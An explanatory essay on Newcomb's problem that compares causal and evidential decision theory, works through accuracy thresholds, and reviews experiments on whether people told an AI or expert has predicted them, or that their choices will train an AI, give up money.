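# Does knowing that one is being predicted change behaviour, and does it matter whether the scan is secret?

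## What does it mean to be predicted, and what can the subject know about it?

People often forecast what somebody else will choose and act on the forecast before the choice is made. A bank sets the terms of a loan by what it expects of the borrower, and a chess player prepares for the opening her opponent usually plays. Decision theorists study a simplified version with two parties, a Predictor and a subject whose choice the Predictor forecasts. The Predictor first gathers information about the subject, perhaps by measuring her brain, interviewing her or going through her records. This step is called the scan. The Predictor then forecasts her choice and acts on the forecast in a way that matters to her, such as by setting money aside for her.

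A subject who learns that somebody has forecast her choice can take that into account when she chooses, whereas a planet moves the same way whether or not an astronomer has computed its orbit. Whether people do take it into account and whether they have good reason to are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on exactly what the subject knows.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the literature starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb thought up in 1960. He never published it, according to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) sets the puzzle in a facility with separate rooms, which makes the order of events clear.

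The subject first spends a short while in an examination room, where the Predictor studies her without changing how she thinks. After she leaves, the Predictor forecasts what she will do and fills two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expects her to take only that box, and nothing if the Predictor expects her to take both. Nobody can alter the contents after that. The subject then enters a second room, where she has pen, paper and plenty of time, and takes either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). She knows the rules and that the Predictor is usually right, but she does not know what the Predictor forecast for her.

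With M for the prize that depends on the prediction and k for the smaller sum that is there in any case, the payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Subject takes both boxes | M + k = $1,001,000 | k = $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But if the Predictor is usually right, most subjects are in the top left cell or the bottom right one, where the one-boxers are far richer. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) shows that the comparison depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are instead labelled "Predictor is right" and "Predictor is wrong", neither choice pays more in both.

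Two theories of rational choice give different answers to the puzzle. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The subject's choice cannot affect the contents of the opaque box, which were settled earlier, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The news that one has taken only the opaque box means that it very probably contains a million dollars, so an evidential decision theorist, on the usual understanding, takes only that box.

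The formulas differ in a single term. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, writes both as sums over the possible states S of the world, which the act does not influence (here, the opaque box is full or it is empty):

- evidential value of act A = Σ Pr(S | A) × V(S and A)
- causal value of act A = Σ Pr(S) × V(S and A)

V is the value of the outcome. The evidential sum weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act, while the causal sum weights it by the probability of the state alone.

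### How accurate must the Predictor be?

Let R be the Predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice made. Suppose for simplicity that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability R, and a two-boxer finds it with probability 1 − R, so the evidential values are:

- one-boxing: R × M
- two-boxing: (1 − R)(M + k) + R × k = k + (1 − R)M

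One-boxing has the higher value when RM > k + (1 − R)M. Collecting terms turns this into (2R − 1)M > k, and so

R > 1/2 + k/(2M).

For the classic sums, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. At R = 0.9, the evidential values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. The causal calculation has no threshold because it does not include R. If the subject thinks, before choosing, that the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth pM to her and two-boxing is worth pM + k, which is k more whatever the value of p.

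The threshold depends only on the ratio of k to M, and as the prize shrinks towards the sure sum, the Predictor has to be much more accurate for one-boxing to have the higher evidential value. A prize ten times the sure sum puts the threshold at 0.55. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a version played for real money, with a prize of $3 and a sure $1, which puts the threshold at 2/3. If the Predictor is right 60 percent of the time, one-boxing in the classic game has an evidential value of $600,000, against $401,000 for two-boxing. In the $3 game the values are $1.80 and $2.20, so even an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes. These calculations assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the subject as the last, and the threshold changes if it is not.

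Nozick thought that opinions would divide only if the Predictor were almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were only 0.6. Neal believes that many people would still take one. Neither offers data, but the arithmetic shows that the two theories recommend different choices even when the Predictor is far from infallible.

R is the Predictor's accuracy *given the choice*, which can differ from its overall accuracy. Neal recounts that when the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard the puzzle, he saw nothing odd in a Predictor who was right 90 percent of the time, because he thought nearly everyone would take both boxes and the Predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody. Such a Predictor is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, and the opaque box is always empty. If the accuracy is R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for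 two-boxers, the condition for evidential one-boxing becomes R₁ + R₂ > 1 + k/M. Stalnaker's Predictor fails this condition because it has R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1. High overall accuracy is therefore a reason to one-box only if the Predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

### Four things the subject may know

In the wording of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the agent in Newcomb's problem is aware of the set-up but does not know which prediction the Predictor has made. "The set-up" covers several things, and a subject can know some of them without the others:

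- That a prediction exists. Naito and Shirado told their participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and gave them neither the prediction nor any figure for its accuracy.
- What the prediction is. If the second box is transparent too, the subject can see whether the million is there, and can work out the forecast from that.
- When the scan took place. In Gallow's retelling, the subject learns that an "evil genius" scanned her brain several years ago.
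- How the prediction works. Neal borrows from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) a game-show contestant who knows that the oracle asked her just one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy.

A subject who knows how a prediction was made can sometimes work out what it was. The contestant's friends in her department scoff at anyone who passes up $1,000. From that and the oracle's single question, she can deduce that the oracle expects her to take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. She is then in the same position as someone who can see into the box. Neal observes that causal and evidential decision theorists mostly agree she should then take both, though a few writers who hold neither theory would still take one. Schmidtz and Wright say they would take one box if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, but would take both if the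 opaque box became transparent.

Neal gives a numerical example with invented proportions. Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent to a group in which 55 percent do. A Predictor who goes with the majority in each group correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To even out the two figures, the Predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and, at random, for about 14 percent of the larger. This gives an R of 0.77 for both kinds of chooser, well over the threshold, without a brain scanner.

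Suppose a subject learns the whole method and which group she is in. The million is certainly there if she is in the smaller group, and there is a 14 percent chance of it if she is in the larger one. Either way, her choice gives no further evidence about the box, so Pr(S | A) equals Pr(S), the two sums are equal, and both theories favour two-boxing. If she knows the method but not her group, her choice is still evidence about the group and hence about the box, and R stays at 0.77 for her. Neal points out that such ignorance is hard to believe in when the groups depend on age or birthplace, but quite easy when they depend on brain volume or a gene variant.

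The subject may also know things about herself that the Predictor missed. If the contestant had worked in military intelligence before studying philosophy, she might doubt that the oracle's record with ordinary philosophy students applied to her. The threshold is relevant to her decision only if R is the accuracy she can reasonably expect in her own case.

### Reading a state and forecasting an act

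A Predictor can work in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can detect what the subject intends at the time of the scan and assume the intention will last (a state reading), or it can predict the final choice, allowing for changes of mind after the scan (an act forecast).

Kavka (1983), in *The toxin puzzle*, gives an unusually pure example of reading a state. A billionaire offers a reward to someone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner checks for the intention. If the subject has it, she is paid hours before the time for drinking, and she keeps the money even if she doesn't drink the toxin. A Predictor who used the same scanner to forecast the drinking would have to assume that the intention lasted until the afternoon. If one subject in five changed her mind overnight, the Predictor's forecasts would be wrong one time in five, even if the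 scanner never misread an intention.

Some readers of *Scientific American* hoped to exploit this gap. Nozick reviewed their letters about Newcomb's problem for Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 guest instalment of Gardner's column in the magazine. Several wrote that if the Predictor was still gathering information while they thought, they would do their best to decide on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick replied that they gave the Predictor "too little credit". The plan might work against a state reading, if a person can sincerely form an intention she hopes to abandon, but it fails against an act forecast because a late change of heart is part of what the Predictor forecasts.

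A prediction can be an act forecast with or without a brain scan. Neal's Predictor only counts how often people in each group one-box, but still makes act forecasts, because the counts record what people finally took, after any wavering. A brain scan can also support an act forecast if brain states are linked to later acts in the right way. Gallow reports that the philosopher James Joyce builds such a link into his definition of Newcomb's problem: for each act there is a brain state at the time of the scan, and the subject is certain that she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state. Neal thinks requiring a brain scan is an undue restriction, and doubts that a brain state alone would be enough for highly reliable prediction.

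### Announced, secret and unsuspected scans

Scans can be announced, secret or unsuspected, depending on what the subject knows about them. In an announced scan, she knows the time in advance, as Kavka's subject knows that the scanner will read her at midnight. In a secret scan, she knows or suspects that a scan will happen or has happened, but she doesn't know when. For example, someone might tell her that the Predictor will scan her on some day this year. In an unsuspected scan, she has no idea that there is a scan.

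These labels describe what the subject knows at a given moment, so a scan can move from one to another. When the evil genius in Gallow's story scanned the subject's brain, the scan was unsuspected. By the time she has to choose, she has heard about it but knows only that it happened several years ago, so it is now a secret scan in her past, and it is too late to prepare for it. An announced scan gives the subject a chance to prepare, and Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that even a causal decision theorist should use it. If she can irrevocably resolve to one-box before the scan (usually called a commitment), her resolution causes the Predictor to fill the box.

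### When the subject has no idea

In Gallow's story, the evil genius asks the subject for £1,000 when she already has an envelope with a cheque in it. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted that she would pay, and for £1,000 if not. If the genius never tells her about the scan or this rule, she has no belief that connects paying with the size of the cheque, so for her the probability of a large cheque is the same whether she pays or refuses. Causal and evidential decision theorists would then both advise her to keep her £1,000.

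In a single encounter, a reward can motivate someone only through what she believes about it, and that belief can affect her even if neither the reward nor the prediction is real. Naito and Shirado's participants were in the opposite position to the uninformed subject: they had been given a reason to wonder what their AI system had foreseen, though it made no actual predictions. If the genius came back every week, however, a subject might notice that generosity was rewarded, or become generous out of habit without ever noticing why.

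The uninformed subject still gets a cheque, and which one depends on her disposition. If the genius is right 60 percent of the time about payers and refusers alike, people disposed to hand over the money end up with £599,400 on average and people disposed to refuse with £400,600. The prediction leaves payers richer than refusers without changing anyone's behaviour. A prediction can also affect what a person does later if others treat her differently because of it, as when a teacher who expects little of a pupil sets her easier work.

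## Do people choose differently when told that they have been predicted?

To find out whether a prediction changes people's choices, an experimenter needs two groups who face the same boxes, one that believes a Predictor has forecast its choices and one that doesn't. Most experiments on Newcomb's problem have only the first group, so they don't show how people would have chosen without that belief. Naito and Shirado included both groups in their $3 game. Their paper, which first appeared in March 2026 as *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* and was later retitled, covers four studies with 1,305 participants from the online panel Prolific.

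### The same boxes with and without a Predictor

In the first study, 200 participants read the rules, passed a comprehension check and then took either Box B alone or both boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing. Half the participants read that an AI system had filled Box B according to its prediction of their choice, and the other half read that a random picker wheel had determined its contents. In the AI group, 41 of 100 took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group. No AI actually made predictions, and the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so each of the 41 could have had $4 by taking both boxes.

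In the wheel group, 26 people left the dollar, though neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives them a reason to, since a random wheel carries no information about what they will do. Some may have misread the rules or clicked carelessly, and others may have liked the idea of a gamble. The AI group presumably contained such people too, so the effect of mentioning a prediction is nearer to the 15-percentage-point difference between the groups than to the full 41 percent.

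The second study, about ten months later, had 601 participants and tested whether contact with the Predictor made a difference. Half of the AI group first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in hard work or luck, and whether they would stake the purchase on a coin toss. The chatbot was told to finish by describing the participant's personality and saying that it knew what the participant would do next, without revealing what that was. The other half only read that an AI system had predicted them. In the random groups, half of the participants watched ten trial draws and the rest watched none.

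The conversation was meant to make participants feel understood and predicted, but it did not increase one-boxing. After the conversation, 42.0 percent took one box, compared with 45.0 percent without it. In both random groups, 15.3 percent took one box.

Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado put the odds ratio at 3.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. In the AI groups, 43 percent of people left the dollar, compared with 18 percent in the random groups. One-boxing was therefore less than 3.39 times as common, because the odds are the number of one-boxers for each two-boxer. Calculated from the counts, the odds ratio is about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second. Most of that gap comes from the random groups, since the AI groups behaved much alike in both studies. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size depends a good deal on how many people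 in the random groups leave the dollar.

### Predictions by a human expert

The third study used everyday situations instead of boxes. Each of 303 participants read three short stories, one with no Predictor, one with a human expert as Predictor and one with an AI. In the first story, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job by predicting whether she would go to interviews elsewhere, and an equally attractive company now invites her to an interview. In the second, a mobile phone provider has given a discounted plan to customers it expects to use little data, and the reader can claim a free 5 GB coupon. In the third, a freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it expects to apply only for that task. Declining the interview, declining the coupon and applying only for the well-paid task correspond to one-boxing.

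Participants made the one-box choice in 10.6 percent of cases with no Predictor, 26.7 percent when the Predictor was an AI and 36.6 percent when it was a human expert. The effect therefore occurs with human predictors as well as machines, and if anything people gave more weight to an experienced manager than to an AI.

These choices cost nobody any money, though, and the reasons participants gave show that other things also influenced their answers. One participant did not want to work for a company that used AI in hiring. Someone who goes to the second interview because they dislike the first company counts as a two-boxer, which may explain part of the gap between the AI and the human expert. Another participant wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although in the story the platform had already finished its screening. If this participant thought that applying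 for both tasks would cause the rejection, even a causal decision theorist would advise applying for only one.

### Did participants think the Predictor was accurate enough?

Naito and Shirado call the effect "predictive binding". On their account, a participant expects to make a certain choice, assumes that the AI has predicted it, and then treats her eventual choice as carrying it out. The prediction and the choice become linked in her mind, and she sees only two possible results, $3 from one box or $1 from two. For this to happen, she must believe both that the AI can tell what she expects to do (perceived predictiveness) and that she will do it (internal coherence).

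The second study measured the first belief. After choosing, but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the AI would match their choice if they played 100 times from a fresh start. The average estimate was 62.1 without the conversation and 62.9 with it, compared with about 50 in the random groups. Participants therefore thought the AI had some skill at predicting their choices, although nobody had told them it did.

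The average belief is still below the 2/3 required for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box at these payoffs, so a participant who held that belief and followed the theory would have taken both boxes.

Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers (p = 0.080 without the conversation and 0.634 with it). One-boxers should have given higher estimates if the one-boxing came from a minority whose estimates were much higher than the average. The p-value without the conversation is low enough that a modest difference may exist there.

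Another problem is that the survey asked each participant to estimate the AI's accuracy only for the choice she had made. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box only if the estimated accuracies for both choices add up to more than 1 + k/M, which is 4/3 here. Someone who thinks that the AI recognises 62 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers has a sum of 1.42, and so has an evidential reason to take one box. If most people put both figures near 62 percent, their sum is only about 1.24, which is too low, but the survey answers don't distinguish this case from the first.

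Since one-boxers did not trust the AI noticeably more than two-boxers did, Naito and Shirado infer that internal coherence explained the difference in their choices. They support this with a model of the choice. In it, a participant with full coherence makes the evidential calculation, using her own estimate of the AI's accuracy, and one with no coherence makes the causal calculation. They compared four models by a standard score on which lower is better. Random choice scored 830, purely causal reasoning 729, purely evidential reasoning 716 and a mixture of the two 713.

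The comparison supports the theory less than it may appear to. The causal model gives every participant the same chance of one-boxing, so it cannot reproduce a difference between the AI and random groups, whatever caused it. The mixture model does barely better than the evidential model. In the mixture, the estimated weight of evidential reasoning was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups, but the probability that the weight really is higher in the AI groups was only 82.6 percent, which Naito and Shirado themselves say is not decisive. The data could hardly settle the matter, because most people in the random groups were close to believing that the device is right half the time. A participant who believes this finds two-boxing better by k on both the causal and the evidential calculation, so her choice is little evidence of which one she used.

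None of the models includes a participant who thinks her choice can affect the box, or one who tries to outguess the AI. The explanations people wrote suggest that at least the second kind took part. Naito and Shirado print the reasons of six one-boxers as representative, and three of the six said they had done the opposite of what they thought the AI would predict. One had gathered from the conversation that the AI expected her to go for the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". If she was right about the AI's prediction, the rules meant that Box B was empty and she would get nothing. She may have believed that surprising the AI earned the $3.

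Only one of the six quotations comes close to predictive binding. This participant would normally have taken both boxes, but assumed that the AI was highly accurate and decided to "commit fully to Box B". The quotations show that people left the dollar for different and even opposite reasons, but they were chosen, so they don't show how common each reason was.

One-boxers tended to have a greater taste for risk and higher AI literacy, but one-boxing was not associated with beliefs about free will or determinism. Two-boxers kept whatever was in Box B as well as the safe dollar, but some participants may have seen the choice as a safe dollar against a gamble for three, which could explain the link with risk. The link with AI literacy is evidence against the idea that people one-boxed because they knew little about AI.

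### What did one-boxing cost?

According to Naito and Shirado, one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 percent. Both figures assume a Predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone. If it always predicts one-boxing, two-boxers get $4 and one-boxers get $3. Since 42.9 percent of people one-boxed, each giving up a quarter of the possible $4, the average loss is 10.7 percent. If it always predicts two-boxing, two-boxers get $1 and one-boxers get nothing, so the average loss is 42.9 percent.

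The comparison is with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. But 18 percent of the random groups also left the dollar, and measured against them, the loss associated with the AI is about 6.5 to 30 percent. If the Predictor could tell one-boxers from two-boxers, one-boxers would earn more. At 90 percent accuracy for both kinds of chooser, they would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. One-boxers lost money because nothing was being predicted, so the finding does not apply to systems that do predict.

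### Five rounds against the same prediction

In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had earned. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and always predicted two-boxing for the other half. Nobody told them that the predictions were fixed.

In the group for which the AI always predicted one-boxing, the share of one-boxers stayed level. In the group for which it always predicted two-boxing, the share fell from about 51 percent in the first round to 31 percent in the fifth. The AI's apparent accuracy in this second group rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent, although the program had learned nothing. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling dynamic, in which people's belief in the prediction changes their behaviour until the prediction looks right.

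Learning from payoffs is a simpler explanation that could account for the behaviour in both halves of the study. When the prediction was always two-boxing, one-boxers earned nothing each round, while two-boxers earned $1. Anyone who drops a choice that has just paid nothing will switch to two boxes, whatever she thinks of the AI. In the other half, one-boxers earned $3 and two-boxers $4, so neither had a disappointing result to react to, and behaviour hardly changed.

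Separating the explanations would require a group who found Box B empty five times in a row but were told nothing about a prediction. Naito and Shirado left out a random control because a truly random device cannot be relied on to give the same result every time, and describing a fixed one as random would have deceived participants. They could have avoided both problems by telling participants that the experimenter filled the box or left it empty according to a schedule, without revealing the schedule.

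They also point out that one-boxing in the last round, at 31 percent, was still about twice the 15.3 percent of the earlier random groups. This is better evidence that the idea of a prediction persists, since these participants had already seen four empty boxes. But the comparison is between people from different studies, and the random groups played only once. Participants' trust in the AI also changed somewhat with experience. Their estimates of its accuracy rose by about one point per round when it always predicted two-boxing, and fell by slightly more than one point per round when it always predicted one-boxing.

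### Small changes of wording

Naito and Shirado's participants did not know how good the Predictor was. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with a Predictor that had made two million predictions without an error. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. The Predictor, a machine, has already predicted whether they will take it, and has put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

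In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8 percent) refused the money. In the second, 31 of 92 (33.7 percent) did, although both groups had heard the same things about the machine's record. This drop of 51 percentage points is about twice the difference between Naito and Shirado's AI and random groups.

The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. It added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive and predicts from that, so that people would be less likely to think it sees the future. It also asked four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two, and recruited people through Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk.

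The researchers think the comprehension questions are a more likely cause than the sentence. The two questions in the first experiment covered only the cases in which the machine is right, where someone who refuses gets $1,000,000 and someone who takes the money gets $1,000. The questions in the second experiment were meant to cover the other two cases as well, so participants had to work out that someone who refuses can end up with nothing and someone who takes the money can end up with $1,001,000. Working this out took them through the main argument for two-boxing.

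The results may also reflect who was excluded. The researchers dropped 244 of 343 people from the first experiment and 228 of 320 from the second, about 71 percent in each, for failing attention checks or comprehension questions, some of which were about an unrelated story. Everyone left in the second sample had correctly answered what happens when the machine is wrong. People who found such an error unthinkable, and who might have been the keenest one-boxers, were more likely to answer wrongly and be excluded. The questions may therefore have changed people's minds, or they may only have changed which people were counted. The wording, the questions and the panel all changed together, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each contributed.

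The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist who takes the money should hope to hear that she refused it, because that would mean she was almost certainly rich. Of the 61 people who took the money in the second experiment, 56 preferred to hear that they had taken it. This makes it doubtful that they had noticed the evidence their choice gave about the bank account and then set it aside on principle. Some may never have connected their choice with the bank account, like the two-boxer in Naito and Shirado's study who "did not fully consider what the AI would predict".

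### Quasi-magical thinking

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) offered a well-known explanation of one-boxing. Its 40 participants had already answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. As Neal recounts, the experimenters then told participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choices in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B might hold 250. The experimenters said that 92 percent of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of two-boxers.

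Twenty-six of the 40 participants (65 percent) took only Box B. On the stated figures, taking only Box B had an evidential expected value of 230 points and taking both boxes had one of 62.5, so an evidential decision theorist would also have taken only Box B. The program did not exist. Neal doubts that this was a proper Newcomb problem, partly because the stakes were about a dollar and the participants probably spent little time thinking.

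Shafir and Tversky thought that the 65 percent who took one box were engaged in "quasi-magical thinking" rather than following evidential decision theory. People who think this way act as if they could influence something that they do not really believe they can influence. Someone who thinks magically believes that taking one box puts the money there, whereas a quasi-magical thinker takes one box but would deny believing this if asked. In a medical experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), which Arad summarises in a paper on magical thinking, participants similarly chose actions that would lead to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions could not affect their health.

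In the Prisoner's Dilemma questions, some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to cooperate or defect, but cooperated when they did not know it. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggest that people who face an uncertain event are often reluctant to think through what they would want in each case. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more whether the opaque box is full or empty, but someone who never considers the two cases separately does not see this.

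*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* proposes a different mechanism. When two things almost always go together, people may tacitly treat one as the cause of the other, without believing that a choice can affect the past. Both explanations fit the drop in one-boxing after four comprehension questions, because the questions make people separate the cases and also show them that the money does not depend on the choice. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by keeping the four questions and varying the machine's record of accurate predictions. The tacit causal rule should weaken as the record gets worse, but reluctance to think through the cases need not change.

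Evidential decision theorists can object that both explanations assume one-boxing is a mistake, which the choices alone cannot establish. A participant who accepted the figures of 92 and 17 percent and maximised evidential value would also have taken one box. Her reasons would be more informative than her choice, but people do not always report their reasons reliably.

The figures from these experiments vary widely:

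| Experiment | What participants heard about accuracy | Stakes | Took one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito and Shirado, AI groups | Nothing | $1 and $3, real | 43% of 401 |
| Naito and Shirado, random groups | No prediction | $1 and $3, real | 18% of 400 |
| Shafir and Tversky | Right for 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers | 20 and 250 points, real but small | 65% of 40 |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | Never wrong in two million predictions | $1,000 and $1,000,000, imaginary | 84.8% of 99 |
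| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | Never wrong in two million predictions | $1,000 and $1,000,000, imaginary | 33.7% of 92 |

One-boxing rates also vary across older surveys. Of the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem in 1974, 483 (74 percent) would have taken one box, but they had chosen to write and had just read arguments for both sides. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants. There is probably no single "natural" rate of one-boxing. Among the rows of the table that involve a prediction, the last two are the furthest apart, although they have the same stakes and record of accuracy.

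### Real predictions and the timing of the scan

The Predictors in all these experiments were fictional, but forecasting such choices from ordinary data seems possible. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an experiment that recorded how participants moved the mouse while they read about the task and while they decided. The experimenters used these movements to predict choices with 73 percent accuracy before participants made them. If predictions in the $3 game were 73 percent accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing would have an evidential value of $2.19, against $1.81 for two-boxing.

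As with Stalnaker's Predictor, however, an overall figure of 73 percent could come from predicting the more common choice for everybody. Shafir and Tversky gave separate figures for the two choices. In their data, a simple rule based on the Prisoner's Dilemma answers would have identified 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

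In every box experiment the supposed prediction comes before the choice, and no experimenter varied what participants knew about its timing. The game-show machine gathers its information before people arrive, and the MIT program supposedly ran throughout the session. Naito and Shirado came closest to testing whether this knowledge matters, by having some participants talk with the AI after reading the rules. Those who recognised the conversation as the scan could present themselves as one-boxers, while the rest of the AI group never saw a scan. One-boxing was about equally common in both groups. But the comparison was meant to test contact with the AI, and it also changed how personal the prediction seemed. The experiments on Newcomb choices therefore cannot show whether an announced scan affects people more than a secret one, though researchers have compared hidden and disclosed predictions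 in other games.

### When choices will train an AI

People may also change their behaviour when they learn that a machine will learn from their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though this costs them money.

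Some participants were told that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the research, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6. Participants who believed they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. The others were not told about any training, so their choices show how people play when they don't suspect that a machine is learning from them.

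This looks like the box experiments, since people again give up money because of what they believe about a machine. But the AI in Naito and Shirado's story has made its prediction before the participant chooses, whereas an AI in training learns from the choice afterwards. Rejecting a mean offer can teach it something, so a participant who wants AI systems to behave fairly has a reason to reject the offer, even under causal decision theory. She may also gain from it if she meets the same AI later. In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool asked whether people still change their behaviour when the training brings them no benefit, and found that they do.

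People might change their behaviour through calculation or more automatically. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes an intuitive response that follows social norms from the deliberate pursuit of personal gain. WashU reports that participants kept seeking fair splits after hearing that their decisions would no longer train the AI. This is hard to explain by calculation alone, since they could no longer teach the AI anything. They may have continued out of a habit formed during training.

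## Does a prediction already made give a rational agent reason to choose differently?

Without the Predictor, anyone who wants money would take both of Newcomb's boxes. Knowing that a prediction has already been made doesn't let the subject change what is in the boxes, but it leads her to believe that the contents of the opaque box probably match her choice. Under causal decision theory, this belief gives her no reason to choose differently, so she still takes both. Under evidential decision theory, and some newer theories that evaluate her way of deciding instead of the single act, it can give her reason to take only the opaque box.

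### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for two-boxing is an argument from dominance. Yudkowsky, who rejects its conclusion, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. The opaque box already holds the million or is already empty.
2. The subject's choice cannot affect which.
3. Taking both pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty.
4. When one act pays more in every possible state of the world, and the choice has no effect on which state is the actual one, a rational agent performs that act (the dominance principle).

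Without its clause about effects, the principle would give bad advice. A student may enjoy the evening before an exam more if she doesn't revise, whether she is going to pass or fail, but that is a poor argument against revising, because revising affects whether she passes. The subject's choice, however, cannot affect what is in the opaque box. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one through its open back. The friend is not allowed to speak, but as Neal notes in retelling the story, the subject knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes whatever the opaque one contains.

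The case for one-boxing is an argument from expected value:

1. Given that the subject takes one box, the million is there with probability R. Given that she takes both, it is there with probability 1 − R.
2. If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the figures in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).
3. A rational agent performs the act with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act.

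The weighting rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which most philosophers knew in 1969. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells.

An evidential decision theorist accepts that her choice cannot affect what is in the box, but she rejects the dominance principle. She thinks dominance is a safe guide only if the probability of each state is the same whichever act she performs, and here a full box is far more probable if she takes only one box. A causal decision theorist accepts that two-boxers usually find the box empty, but she rejects the weighting rule. She thinks the probability of a full box should be the same for both acts, because her choice does not affect it.

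A few philosophers dispute other premises. Gallow reports that Huw Price and Yang Liu deny that the choice has no effect on the box. They think that facts about causation rest on facts about rational choice, so if one-boxing is an effective way to get a million, it counts as a cause of the earlier prediction. Reuben Stern suggests that an agent who thinks she should two-box should also think that the Predictor may be unable to foresee her choice, which undermines the figure of R. Gallow replies that predictability matters only to evidential decision theorists. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not anyone could have predicted this.

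The two sides also read the word "if" differently. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a version of causal decision theory on conditional statements. They write that someone weighing a major decision can rationally ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Suppose the subject takes one box and finds the million. On Gibbard and Harper's reading, if she had taken both boxes, the million would still have been there and the Predictor would have made a mistake. They hold to this even for a Predictor who in fact never errs.

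*Two-boxing is irrational* points out that English also allows the opposite reading. Suppose a man who insists on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. We can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. But the paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want, so we can't use grammar to decide which conditional a rational agent should go by.

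### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Neal traces this objection to Gibbard and Harper. It applies even if the Predictor is only 51 percent accurate, because one-boxers then average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

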